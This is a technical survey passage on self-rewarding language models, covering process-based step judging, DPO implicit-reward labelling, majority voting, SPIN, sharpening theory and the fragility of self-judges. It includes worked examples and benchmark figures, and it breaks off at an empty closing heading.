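A single score for a long mathematical solution does not show where the reasoning went wrong, and language models have difficulty assigning such scores. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge. It agreed with people in 32% of cases when scoring whole solutions and in 88% when comparing two candidates for a single reasoning step.

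Their method therefore builds a solution one step at a time:

1. Given a problem and the steps so far, the policy writes six candidates for the next step.
2. The same policy compares the candidates in pairs and counts each one's wins.
3. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair.
4. The solution continues from the best candidate. If all six have the same number of wins, the method discards the previous step and its preference pair and goes back to try again.

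DPO then trains on these pairs, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

Before self-labelling started, the policy had to learn to write solutions in steps and to compare steps. This stage relied heavily on outside models. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. To create the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on PRM800k, a public dataset of human judgements of reasoning steps. The reward model selected pairs of good and bad steps, and o1 wrote a judgement of each pair. They kept a pair only if o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict whichever step came first, which left about 4,200 training examples.

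The self-labelled rounds were small by comparison, with 400, 800 and 1,200 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | After supervised training | After three self-labelled rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

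Judging single steps clearly did better in these runs, but the averages give a lot of weight to two very small tests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. In the 72-billion-parameter run that judged single steps, three more correct answers on AIME and five more on AMC account for about four fifths of the average gain.

The judge did not improve during self-labelling. Its accuracy on 500 held-out step comparisons fell from 92.8% to 92.2% for the smaller model and stayed at 95.6% for the larger one. The correct labels for this test came from o1 and the reward model, so the result mainly shows how well the policy had learned to imitate them before the first self-labelled round.

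### The implicit reward as a label

A policy trained with DPO can also label responses without a judging prompt, because its implicit reward gives each response a score. These labels can disagree with the ones the model produces when prompted to judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model to make its internal rewards agree. One of its judging prompts includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses.

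Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use only the implicit reward. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already been through DPO. In round $t$, the latest policy $\pi_{t-1}$ writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and each response gets the score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

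where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters. In the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference policy from the original DPO training. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and DPO trains on the pairs with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the new reference.

A response can get a high score without being the policy's most probable answer. Suppose the original reference policy gave answer A a 10% probability and DPO raised it to 40%. The implicit reward then labels A the winner over answer B, although the policy still answers B more often.

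A short calculation shows what repeated labelling of this kind does. Leave out the length penalty, assume unlimited data, and draw each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the implicit reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy after the original DPO training. The first self-labelled round multiplies the probability of each response by $\pi_0/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and renormalises. The implicit reward of the new policy relative to $\pi_0$ is then the same as before, up to a constant for each prompt, so the next round multiplies by the same ratio again. After $t$ rounds,

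$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{t}.$$

In the two-answer example, where the original training raised A from 50% to 80%, self-labelling raises it to 94% and then 98.5%. Iterative DPO with a moving reference and an outside labeller gives the same values. But if noisy labels had caused the original training to lower A to 40%, an outside labeller could correct the error, whereas self-labelling would lower A to 31% and then 23%. In this idealised case, the new labels only repeat the reward the policy has already learned. DICE always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, which pushes the policy further in the same direction. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a real network may also apply the learned reward to new kinds of responses.

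### Length correction and original data in DICE

Without the length penalty, DICE's winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\alpha$ that brought this difference closest to zero, which left the winning responses 21 characters shorter on average. The penalty affects only the choice of pairs, so they could find $\alpha$ without training a model for each candidate value.

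DICE drew half of each round's training pairs from the dataset used in the original DPO training, to stop the policy from relying entirely on an imperfect reward. That data came from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels came from GPT-4, although the DICE paper calls it human preference data. SAIL's self-labelling variant also mixes its own labels with labels from a dataset.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round with Zephyr-7B, which started at 12.7%.

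| Training pairs | No length penalty | Fitted penalty | Twice the fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only self-labelled | 13.3% | 18.9% | 14.4% |
| Half self-labelled, half original | 15.9% | 19.0% | 14.9% |

Most of the improvement depended on the length penalty. With the penalty at its fitted value, mixing in the original data added almost nothing in this round. After two rounds, DICE raised Zephyr to 20.7% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.2% to 27.6%. Chen, Liu and colleagues report no improvement beyond three rounds.

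In the same experiments, a prompted judge led to lower final scores, 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama 3. This is only weak evidence that the implicit reward labels better, because the description of the prompted judge mentions no length correction. In Zephyr's first round, the prompted judge reached 15.4%, about the same as DICE without its length penalty.

A more direct test compared the labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, and a separate reward model trained on the same original data agreed on 62.4%. The pairs came from DICE's own training set, and the implicit reward, adjusted for length, had already selected each one as the best and worst of sixteen responses. They should therefore be easier for it to rank than random pairs, which could explain why this result differs from Tang and colleagues' finding that their policies ranked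 pairs of their own responses no better than chance. The selection may also have favoured the implicit reward over the separate reward model.

### Agreement among samples

Several methods use agreement as a substitute for correctness. In the simplest version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If five of eight solutions end in 12, training rewards those five and not the other three. This requires no second model, but the responses must end in something a program can compare, such as a number. Two good essays rarely match word for word, so majority voting does not work for open-ended writing. If most samples share the same mistake, training reinforces it.

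*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem by applying the vote to judgements. The model reads a question and two responses, writes a critique and picks the better response, so there are always the same two possible verdicts. It judges each pair eight times. The label combines the average of these verdicts with the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training.

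Suppose five of the eight new verdicts favour the first response and three favour the second. Counting each verdict for the first as −1 and each for the second as +1 gives an average of −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favoured the second response, their average is +0.5. The two averages sum to +0.25, so the second response wins even though most of the new verdicts favoured the first. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward. Including the earlier labels makes it harder for one unusual batch of verdicts to change the direction of training.

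A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. A matching verdict earns a bonus of 0.1 if its critique closely resembles the model's other critiques of the pair, as measured by a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors. *ConsistRM* therefore has the model supply its own labels for the verdicts but uses a second model for the bonus. It also trains a judge, which developers would still have to use to train a policy.

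The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five preference benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Majority voting alone reached 71.7%, and reinforcement learning with existing preference labels reached 72.5%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.0%, compared with 69.5% for majority voting alone and 69.8% for reinforcement learning with existing labels.

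### Probabilities as labels

The policy's probability for a response can also serve as the reward for that response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method that scores each response by $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ and trains the next policy with a squared loss similar to DPO's. Although the paper groups this score with prompted judges, computing it requires no judging prompt.

At the exact minimum of the loss, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A policy that gives A 60% moves to 69% and then 84%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 31% and then 16%. This is a simple case of sharpening, where training concentrates probability on responses that the model already rates highly. Unlike DICE's score, the raw log-probability ignores the reference policy. It also tends to favour short responses, because each added token can only lower a response's probability.

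*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses another model's probabilities instead. The policy writes a response, and a frozen model from a different family computes the probability of each part. Text to which the second model assigns high probability earns a high reward. This removes the need for human labels during training, but it is not self-labelling. It resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, because the reward pushes the policy towards text that the second model might have written.

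An experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model compares the two approaches. When the second model was a frozen copy of the starting model, the trained policy beat the starting model in 63.0% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. This rose to 70.0% when the second model was a larger Gemma model, and was still 55.8% when it was a network with random weights, which contains no information about language. The self-derived reward therefore contained a useful signal, although part of the gain over 50% may have come from the training procedure.

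Gorbett and Shirazi also report results for RENT, which rewards a policy for confident predictions of its own tokens. From the same Qwen starting point, RENT reached 58.0% and their method reached 71.4%. They list as a limitation that they did not run RENT directly, so it is unclear how much weight the comparison deserves.

### SPIN: the dataset's answer always wins

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that labels responses without judging them. SPIN uses the prompts and answers from supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes a new answer to each prompt, and SPIN always labels the dataset's answer as the winner. A DPO-like loss trains the next policy on these pairs, with the latest policy as the reference.

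If training finds the exact minimum, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. Answers that are more common in the dataset than in the policy's output become more probable. Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers are A and the policy starts at 50%. With $\lambda = 2$, the policy moves to 67%, then 74%, and approaches 80%. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets there in one round. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, exact updates overshoot by more each time and never settle.

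The stable point of SPIN is therefore the dataset's own distribution, even if people would prefer other answers. When the policy writes a better answer than the dataset's, the label is wrong. SPIN can help a policy imitate its data more closely than further supervised training does, but the quality of the dataset limits the result, as Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, using 50,000 prompts from the model's fine-tuning data. The first two rounds added 2.7 and 1.3 points, and later gains were smaller. The SPIN paper describes the winning answers as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in this dataset, so the experiment used answers from a stronger model, although it needed no new labels.

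### Written principles, rubrics and outside checks

Developers can also give the judge written principles, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI in 2022. People then supply the principles instead of labelling every pair of responses. As Yuan and colleagues summarise it, a language model gives feedback on responses and refines them, and the resulting data trains a separate reward model. This reward model stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy, whereas in self-rewarding the labeller changes with each version of the policy.

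A rubric is a list of specific criteria for grading a response. The five-point prompt in self-rewarding is a general rubric that applies to every question. Lambert describes rubrics in current training as prompt-specific AI feedback, so a travel plan and a legal summary could be graded on different criteria.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes this kind of self-judging in a model with one trillion parameters. The model's reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards, which come from outside checks such as whether a program passes its tests. It combines these with a "self-critique rubric reward", so that the model can also judge its own work on tasks that have no automatic check.

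*AudioRSI* (2026), a research paper on models that reason about sound, gives an explicit formula for a similar combination. A copy of the policy compares $K$ reasoning paths with one another. Each path earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the average of these results is its self-critique reward. The total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\mathrm{self\text{-}critique}},$$

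where $R_{\mathrm{outcome}}$ scores the final answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the model's own judgement.

The outcome reward can distinguish a correct answer from the best of several failures, which comparisons alone cannot do. If each pair of paths gets a single verdict, the self-critique rewards in a group always average 0.5, whether all the paths are excellent or all are wrong. A path that wins two comparisons and ties a third gets 0.83 even if its final answer is incorrect. But the outcome reward requires a known answer or some other way to check the result.

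Other developers train a separate judge to apply the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex grading instructions. Its method has several leading models score the same responses and takes the median score for each criterion. It then trains a reward model to reproduce those medians and uses that model to grade the policy. This gives the policy detailed feedback without new human labels, but the grading standard comes from stronger models rather than the policy's own judgement.

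## What self-made labels can teach and how they fail

Unlike outside labels, labels drawn at random from a policy's own preference probabilities cannot reveal that the policy favours the wrong answer, because on average they match what it already predicts. SAIL's self-labelling variants combine both kinds of label, and the two-answer example shows what each contributes.

### SAIL's mixture of labels

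Take a pair that contains both A and B. Let $h$ be the implicit-reward gap in favour of A, $s = \sigma(h)$ the probability of A winning that this gap implies, and $P$ the labeller's probability of preferring A. Ding and colleagues give the policy a share $\lambda$ of the labelling, so the label favours A with probability

$$q = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)P.$$

DPO changes $h$ to increase the expected log-likelihood of the label, $q \ln s + (1-q)\ln(1-s)$. With the label probabilities held fixed, the derivative with respect to $h$ is

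$$q - s = (1-\lambda)(P - s).$$

Suppose the policy prefers A with probability 0.6 and an outside labeller prefers it with probability 0.8. The average push towards A is 0.2 if all labels come from outside, 0.1 if half do, and zero if all come from the policy's own probabilities, so the self-made labels here only dilute the outside ones.

However, $q$ also depends on $h$, because a change in the policy changes its labels. The product rule therefore adds a second term to the gradient:

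$$\lambda\, s(1-s)\,\big[\ln s - \ln(1-s)\big] = \lambda\, s(1-s)\, h.$$

The self-label term always has the same sign as $h$, so it strengthens whichever preference the policy already has. With only self-made labels ($\lambda = 1$), the term is about +0.097 when the policy prefers A with probability 0.6 and −0.097 when that probability is 0.4. The objective is then $s \ln s + (1-s)\ln(1-s)$, the negative entropy of the preference. Training can increase this objective only by making the policy more certain, and the objective contains no information about which answer is better.

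The table compares how strongly different labels push the policy towards A. In the last row, the policy always labels its favoured answer the winner. A small change in $h$ doesn't change that label, so there is no self-label term.

| Source of labels | DPO push at 0.6 | Self-label term at 0.6 | Total at 0.6 | Total at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside labeller | +0.200 | 0 | +0.200 | +0.400 |
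| Half outside, half from the policy's probabilities | +0.100 | +0.049 | +0.149 | +0.151 |
| The policy's probabilities | 0 | +0.097 | +0.097 | −0.097 |
| The policy's favoured answer | +0.400 | 0 | +0.400 | −0.400 |

Mixing in enough outside labels moves the policy in the right direction, but it can still overshoot. With $\beta = 1$, an even reference policy and half of the labels from outside, training settles when the policy prefers A with probability 0.95, well above the labeller's 0.8. If only a fifth of the labels come from outside, the result also depends on where the policy starts. A policy that starts below about 0.4 falls to 0.08, even though the outside labeller usually prefers A.

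In practice, Ding and colleagues weaken the self-label term. In their best small-model run with relabelled pairs, the policy supplied 40% of the labels, and they multiplied the term by 0.2. With those settings, the example stops at 0.83, so the distortion is small.

Relabelling made policies more confident but did not reliably improve their responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it widened the average implicit-reward gap on held-out pairs from 3.32 under DPO to 4.30, but the win rate fell from 39.1% to 36.4%. For the smaller Phi-3, both the gap and the win rate rose.

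The formula for $q$ fits relabelling better than it fits new responses. A dataset has no labels for responses the policy has just written, so in the variant that generates new pairs, the policy alone labels them. The outside labels can help with these pairs only if what the policy learned from old pairs applies to them. Ding and colleagues found that this variant could become unstable when new pairs made up more than 30% of the data or the coefficient on the added gradient terms exceeded 0.4.

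### Where self-made labels get their information

A prompted judge's preferences can differ from the policy's, even when both are the same network. For example, the network may write the correct answer, A, 60% of the time but choose it 75% of the time when asked to compare it with B. The average DPO push toward A is then 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. If the judge chooses A only 45% of the time, the push is −0.15, and training makes the policy less likely to answer correctly. A prompted judge therefore helps only when its verdicts are better than the policy's existing preferences.

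*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve without outside information. According to information theory, a model can't create new information by processing what it already contains, but some of that information may be hard to use when writing. Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one.

The same difference exists for the model's own probabilities. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model.

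For example, suppose a model starts its response with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses equally among ten endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 6%. After "No" it always writes the same ending, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, starts with "Yes" and so produces a 6% response. Sampling five responses and keeping the most probable one finds the 40% response 92% of the time.

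Sharpening trains the model to write such responses directly. The model's score for its own responses, the self-reward, may come from a prompted judge or another measure of confidence, but Huang and colleagues' theorems use the log-probability of the response. They study two ways to sharpen a model:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model writes $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and trains to imitate it.
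- **Reinforcement learning.** The model maximises the self-reward with a KL penalty. If the reward is the log-probability under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, the exact solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this raises a probability of 60% in the two-answer example to 98.9% and lowers one of 40% to 1.1%.

Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's most likely answer is correct. For example, a model might give its most likely answer a probability of 60% on every question in a set where each question has two possible answers. If that answer is right on 70% of the questions, sampling gives the correct answer 54% of the time, and a fully sharpened model does so 70% of the time. If it is right on only 40% of the questions, sharpening lowers accuracy from 48% to 40%. In both cases, the sharpened model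 is always wrong on the questions where its most likely answer is wrong.

Sharpening can also help with long responses. When Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 complete responses often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding. Sharpening needs correct responses to tend to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and this was true of Phi-3.5-Mini's solutions to a set of mathematics problems. For some of the model and task pairs, they then trained the model on its selected responses and kept a significant part of the benefit without drawing many responses at test time.

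Sharpening by fine-tuning also needs coverage, since a model cannot select a response it never samples. If its best response has a probability of 1%, 50 samples include it only 39% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of the reinforcement-learning method that explores deliberately can avoid this requirement.

### A guarantee about the model's own favourites

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this theory to repeated rounds, with each new policy's log-probabilities as the next round's reward. The paper measures the quality of the starting policy by

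$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting policy's most probable response to prompt $x$. A policy that spreads its probability over many responses has a large $\kappa_0$. For long text, the number can be enormous. If no token on the path to the best response has a probability above 90%, a 100-token response gives a $\kappa_0$ of at least 38,000.

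One theorem concerns a single round with $n$ sampled pairs. For some hard problems, the share of prompts on which any such algorithm fails is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. If $\kappa_0$ is comparable to $n$, one round cannot be relied on. With repeated rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many samples then halve the error.

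The definition of failure limits what these results mean. A policy fails on a prompt if it gives its own most probable response a probability of 50% or less. In the two-answer example, a policy that starts at 40% for A eventually almost always answers B. This is a success under the theorem, even though the labeller prefers A. The theorem guarantees convergence towards the model's own most probable answers, but it guarantees alignment only under the separate assumption that those answers are good.

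The result also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the favourite response keeps a minimum probability and a minimum lead over its nearest competitor. These conditions apply to policies that training has not yet produced, so developers cannot check them in advance.

### Overconfident labels

The last row of the earlier table corresponds to a common method. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy choosing labels to minimise its current DPO loss always marks the response with the higher implicit reward as preferred. It also proves that alternating between choosing such labels and training on them converges. Convergence is weak reassurance, because a policy that confidently prefers the worse response can also have a low loss on its own labels.

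The harm is greatest when two responses are about equally good. If the policy prefers A with probability 0.51, drawing labels from its probabilities gives a self-label push of only 0.01, while always labelling A the winner gives a push of 0.49. Under the second method, a tiny and possibly accidental preference has nearly the largest effect a label can have on an undecided policy.

CREAM weakens labels that are likely to be unreliable. The current policy writes several responses, and its implicit reward and the previous policy's implicit reward each rank them. The agreement between the two rankings determines a consistency rate $C$, and the training loss becomes

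$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{label}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{reversed label}).$$

This is the same as training on a label that is correct with probability $C$. If $C = 0.7$ and the policy prefers A with probability 0.6, the push towards A falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and it disappears when the policy reaches 0.7. But if the policy prefers A with probability 0.4, the push is still towards B, even if A is better. CREAM limits the policy's confidence in its mistakes but cannot correct a mistake that both versions of the policy make.

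### When the judge deteriorates with the policy

A prompted judge can also get worse as training changes the network it shares with the policy. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds of self-rewarding, with five responses per prompt. GPT-5 separately judged the responses and the policy's verdicts, but ordinary training did not use its judgements.

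The results differed sharply between models. On a safety task, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that GPT-5 accepted rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, even though nobody had tampered with the prompts or labels. Self-labelling also improved some factual knowledge scores, such as Qwen3-4B's score on the MMLU-Pro question set, which rose from 62.4% to 69.6%.

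Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on its own responses initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. To test whether this difference mattered, Zhu and colleagues kept the starting model the same and lowered the accuracy of its labels. They flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts in the first round, then let training continue.

They also ran a control in which the first round was identical but the original model judged all later responses. The policy kept learning and writing new responses, so the only difference was whether the judge changed with it. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the share of acceptable responses.

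| Correct verdicts in round 1 | Total change, judge updated | Change after round 1, judge updated | Change after round 1, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

When 72.1% of the first labels were correct, the wrong ones lowered performance by only about half a point in the first round. Nearly all the damage came later, as the policy trained on labels from a judge that the first round had already changed. Freezing the judge almost completely prevented this later decline. When most of the first labels were wrong, they also did a lot of direct harm.

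With corrected labels, the same model reached 95.6%, above the 92.2% it reached with its own uncorrected verdicts, so better judging could still improve this policy.

The level of agreement with GPT-5 at which training starts to fail does not work as a general safety threshold, because agreement depends on how many responses are good as well as on how well the judge tells good from bad. GPT-5 accepted 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's initial responses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 that often. The model's actual agreement was lower, at 84.8%, but a judge that approves everything cannot choose a winner from any pair.

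This may also explain a pattern in the failed runs. After three rounds, GPT-5 accepted 45.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses and agreed with 44.4% of its verdicts. The two rates would be equal if Llama-3.2-3B approved every response, so it may have lost most of its ability to reject bad answers.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with training prompts that caused more unreliable verdicts, keeping everything else the same. Performance fell in nearly all settings, and again it kept falling from round to round much more when the judge was not frozen.

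### Keeping the judge stable

CREAM reduced the damage in these experiments but did not prevent it. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 56.4% instead of 45.4%, still far below its initial 88.6%. CREAM produced better final responses than standard self-rewarding in all eight combinations of model and stress test.

Zhu and colleagues' own repair restricts how training can change the judge. It uses 16 fixed question–answer pairs as probes. At the start of each round, the method computes how every parameter affects the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative verdict on each probe. These gradients define the directions in parameter space that change the judge's verdicts. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and $g$ is the usual training gradient, the corrected gradient is

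$$\hat g = g - \alpha\, Q Q^\top g.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correction removes half of the part of the update that would change the verdicts on the probes. The experiments apply it to the optimiser's final step instead of the raw gradient.

The method raised Llama-3.2-3B's final score from 45.4% to 84.4% and lowered the other three models' scores by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. It added 2.4% to the training time of the 8-billion-parameter model. Even with the method, Llama-3.2-3B ended up worse than before self-training began, so a developer would have done better not to train it.

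The correction cannot distinguish useful changes in the judge from harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues checked the removed updates for Llama-3.1-8B against labels from GPT-5. With ordinary prompts, about 45% of what the method removed would have improved the judge and 40% would have made it worse. In a stress test, the shares were 15% and 76%.

Freezing the judge is simpler and did nearly as well. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a final score of 91.5% with a frozen judge, 91.9% with the projection method and 92.2% with unrestricted training. In one stress test, the frozen judge did best of the three for Llama, at 87.7%, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the projection method did better than the frozen judge, at 81.7% against 79.4%. These are single runs, so the small differences do not establish which method is better.

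Developers can also use a few outside labels, kept out of the training data, to check whether the judge is failing. With only 32 labels, estimates of the judge's agreement with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of three to four percentage points, which was small enough to distinguish a healthy run (91.1% agreement) from a damaged one (74.4%).

### Internal judges that disagree

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* found that the prompted judge and the implicit reward often disagree, even though both come from the same network. During three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, they chose different winners in 50% to 52% of newly generated pairs, about as often as if each had chosen at random.

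The prompted judge may be the main problem. On pairs from a public benchmark where it scored the two responses differently, it was only about 50% accurate, so it would disagree with even a perfect judge half the time. The instruction-trained version of Mistral was a better judge, at about 60%, but most of the gain from its self-rewarding run disappears after correcting for response length. Over three rounds, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.1% to 28.4% while its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

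The paper's repair, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), makes two changes to training:

1. When one judge gives either response a probability above 70%, an added loss pulls the other judge's prediction towards it and makes that prediction more confident.
2. DPO trains only on pairs for which both judges currently choose the same winner.

SCIR also averages the prompted judge's predictions over two prompts and both orders of the responses, and it penalises long responses in later rounds. The table gives length-corrected win rates for Mistral-7B.

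| Labeller | Start | After three rounds | Final length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 10.7% | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% | 1,390 |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | 1,291 |
| Both internal judges, with SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% | 1,941 |

SCIR did best by a wide margin, but it differs from the other methods in more than its labeller. For example, it updates the labels continuously during training, while the others fix them at the start of each round. In the last round, the full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. It reached 22.7% without the added loss and 22.4% without selecting pairs by agreement, so neither component alone accounts for most of the gain.

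Agreement is useful evidence only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on 52% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 69% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their accuracy when they agree is still 60%. SCIR's added loss trains the judges to match, which may make them share errors and could undermine its selection rule. This did not happen on the benchmark pairs, at least for the instruction-trained model, whose accuracy on agreed pairs rose with each round.

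### Winners and losers become alike

Preference training needs pairs with a clear difference in quality. In self-rewarding, the current policy writes both responses, so the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score pairs from Llama-3.1-8B. Over four rounds, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

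They argue that this eventually stops DPO from learning. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and they prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. As the representations converge, each pair's contribution to the gradient approaches zero. The proof idealises text by treating a response as a point in a continuous space.

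Noisy labels may become a problem before vanishing gradients do. Suppose a judge's score for each response has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true scores differ by 1.8 points, the judge picks the right winner 99% of the time. If they differ by 0.2 points, it picks the right winner only 61% of the time. The policy can still make large updates from pairs this close, but many of those updates will be in the wrong direction.

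Temporal self-rewarding restores the contrast by using older and newer versions of the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt. The current policy scores all fourteen.
2. The current policy's best response becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the loser.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
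4. If the current policy scores one of these above the existing winner, it replaces that winner. DPO then trains the current policy on the improved pairs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, because each round of theirs takes about twice as much computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Using the old model's rejected responses without the future model gave 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from keeping bad examples in the data.

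The improvement was 12.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama hardly changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary self-rewarding must work at least a little for their method to help. Their method makes differences between responses larger, but the policy still has to identify the better response. Replacing the policy's judgements with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge improved both methods, so label quality remained a limitation.

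### How a small bias becomes a habit

A judge can be accurate overall and still have a bias that training amplifies. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) gives an extreme example from Chinese essay writing. The labeller was a language model separate from the policy, but a policy that judges itself could pass on a bias in the same way.

The judge had to correctly distinguish human-written text from model-written text before it could label any training data. It then compared pairs of essays by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, seeing each pair in both orders. Qian kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, and the judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of them. After DPO on 240 pairs, the policy's median essay was 75 characters long, although the prompts asked for about 300.

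A moderate preference can have such a large effect because the DPO target amplifies it. Suppose a short and a long response are equally probable under the reference policy, and the judge prefers the short one 68% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in this experiment, the target policy writes the short response about 1,900 times as often as the long one. Real responses differ in many other ways, so this example only illustrates the amplification.

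Training on pairs of nearly equal length still produced short essays, which Qian attributes to the link between brevity and the conversational style that the judge preferred. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for giving the winning essay a high probability per token, worked better. At a weight of 0.3, the term restored much of the length but removed the improvement in style. At 0.1, the policy kept the better style and won 77% of 24 blind comparisons with the starting model, counting ties as half.

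It is less clear how well this repair restored the length, because the paper gives conflicting medians for the final policy: 213 characters in the text and 156 in the results table, compared with 237 for the starting model. The imitation term left the judge unchanged. The judge still chose the shorter essay 62% of the time, even when the two essays were within 30 characters of each other in length.

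## How large the reported gains are

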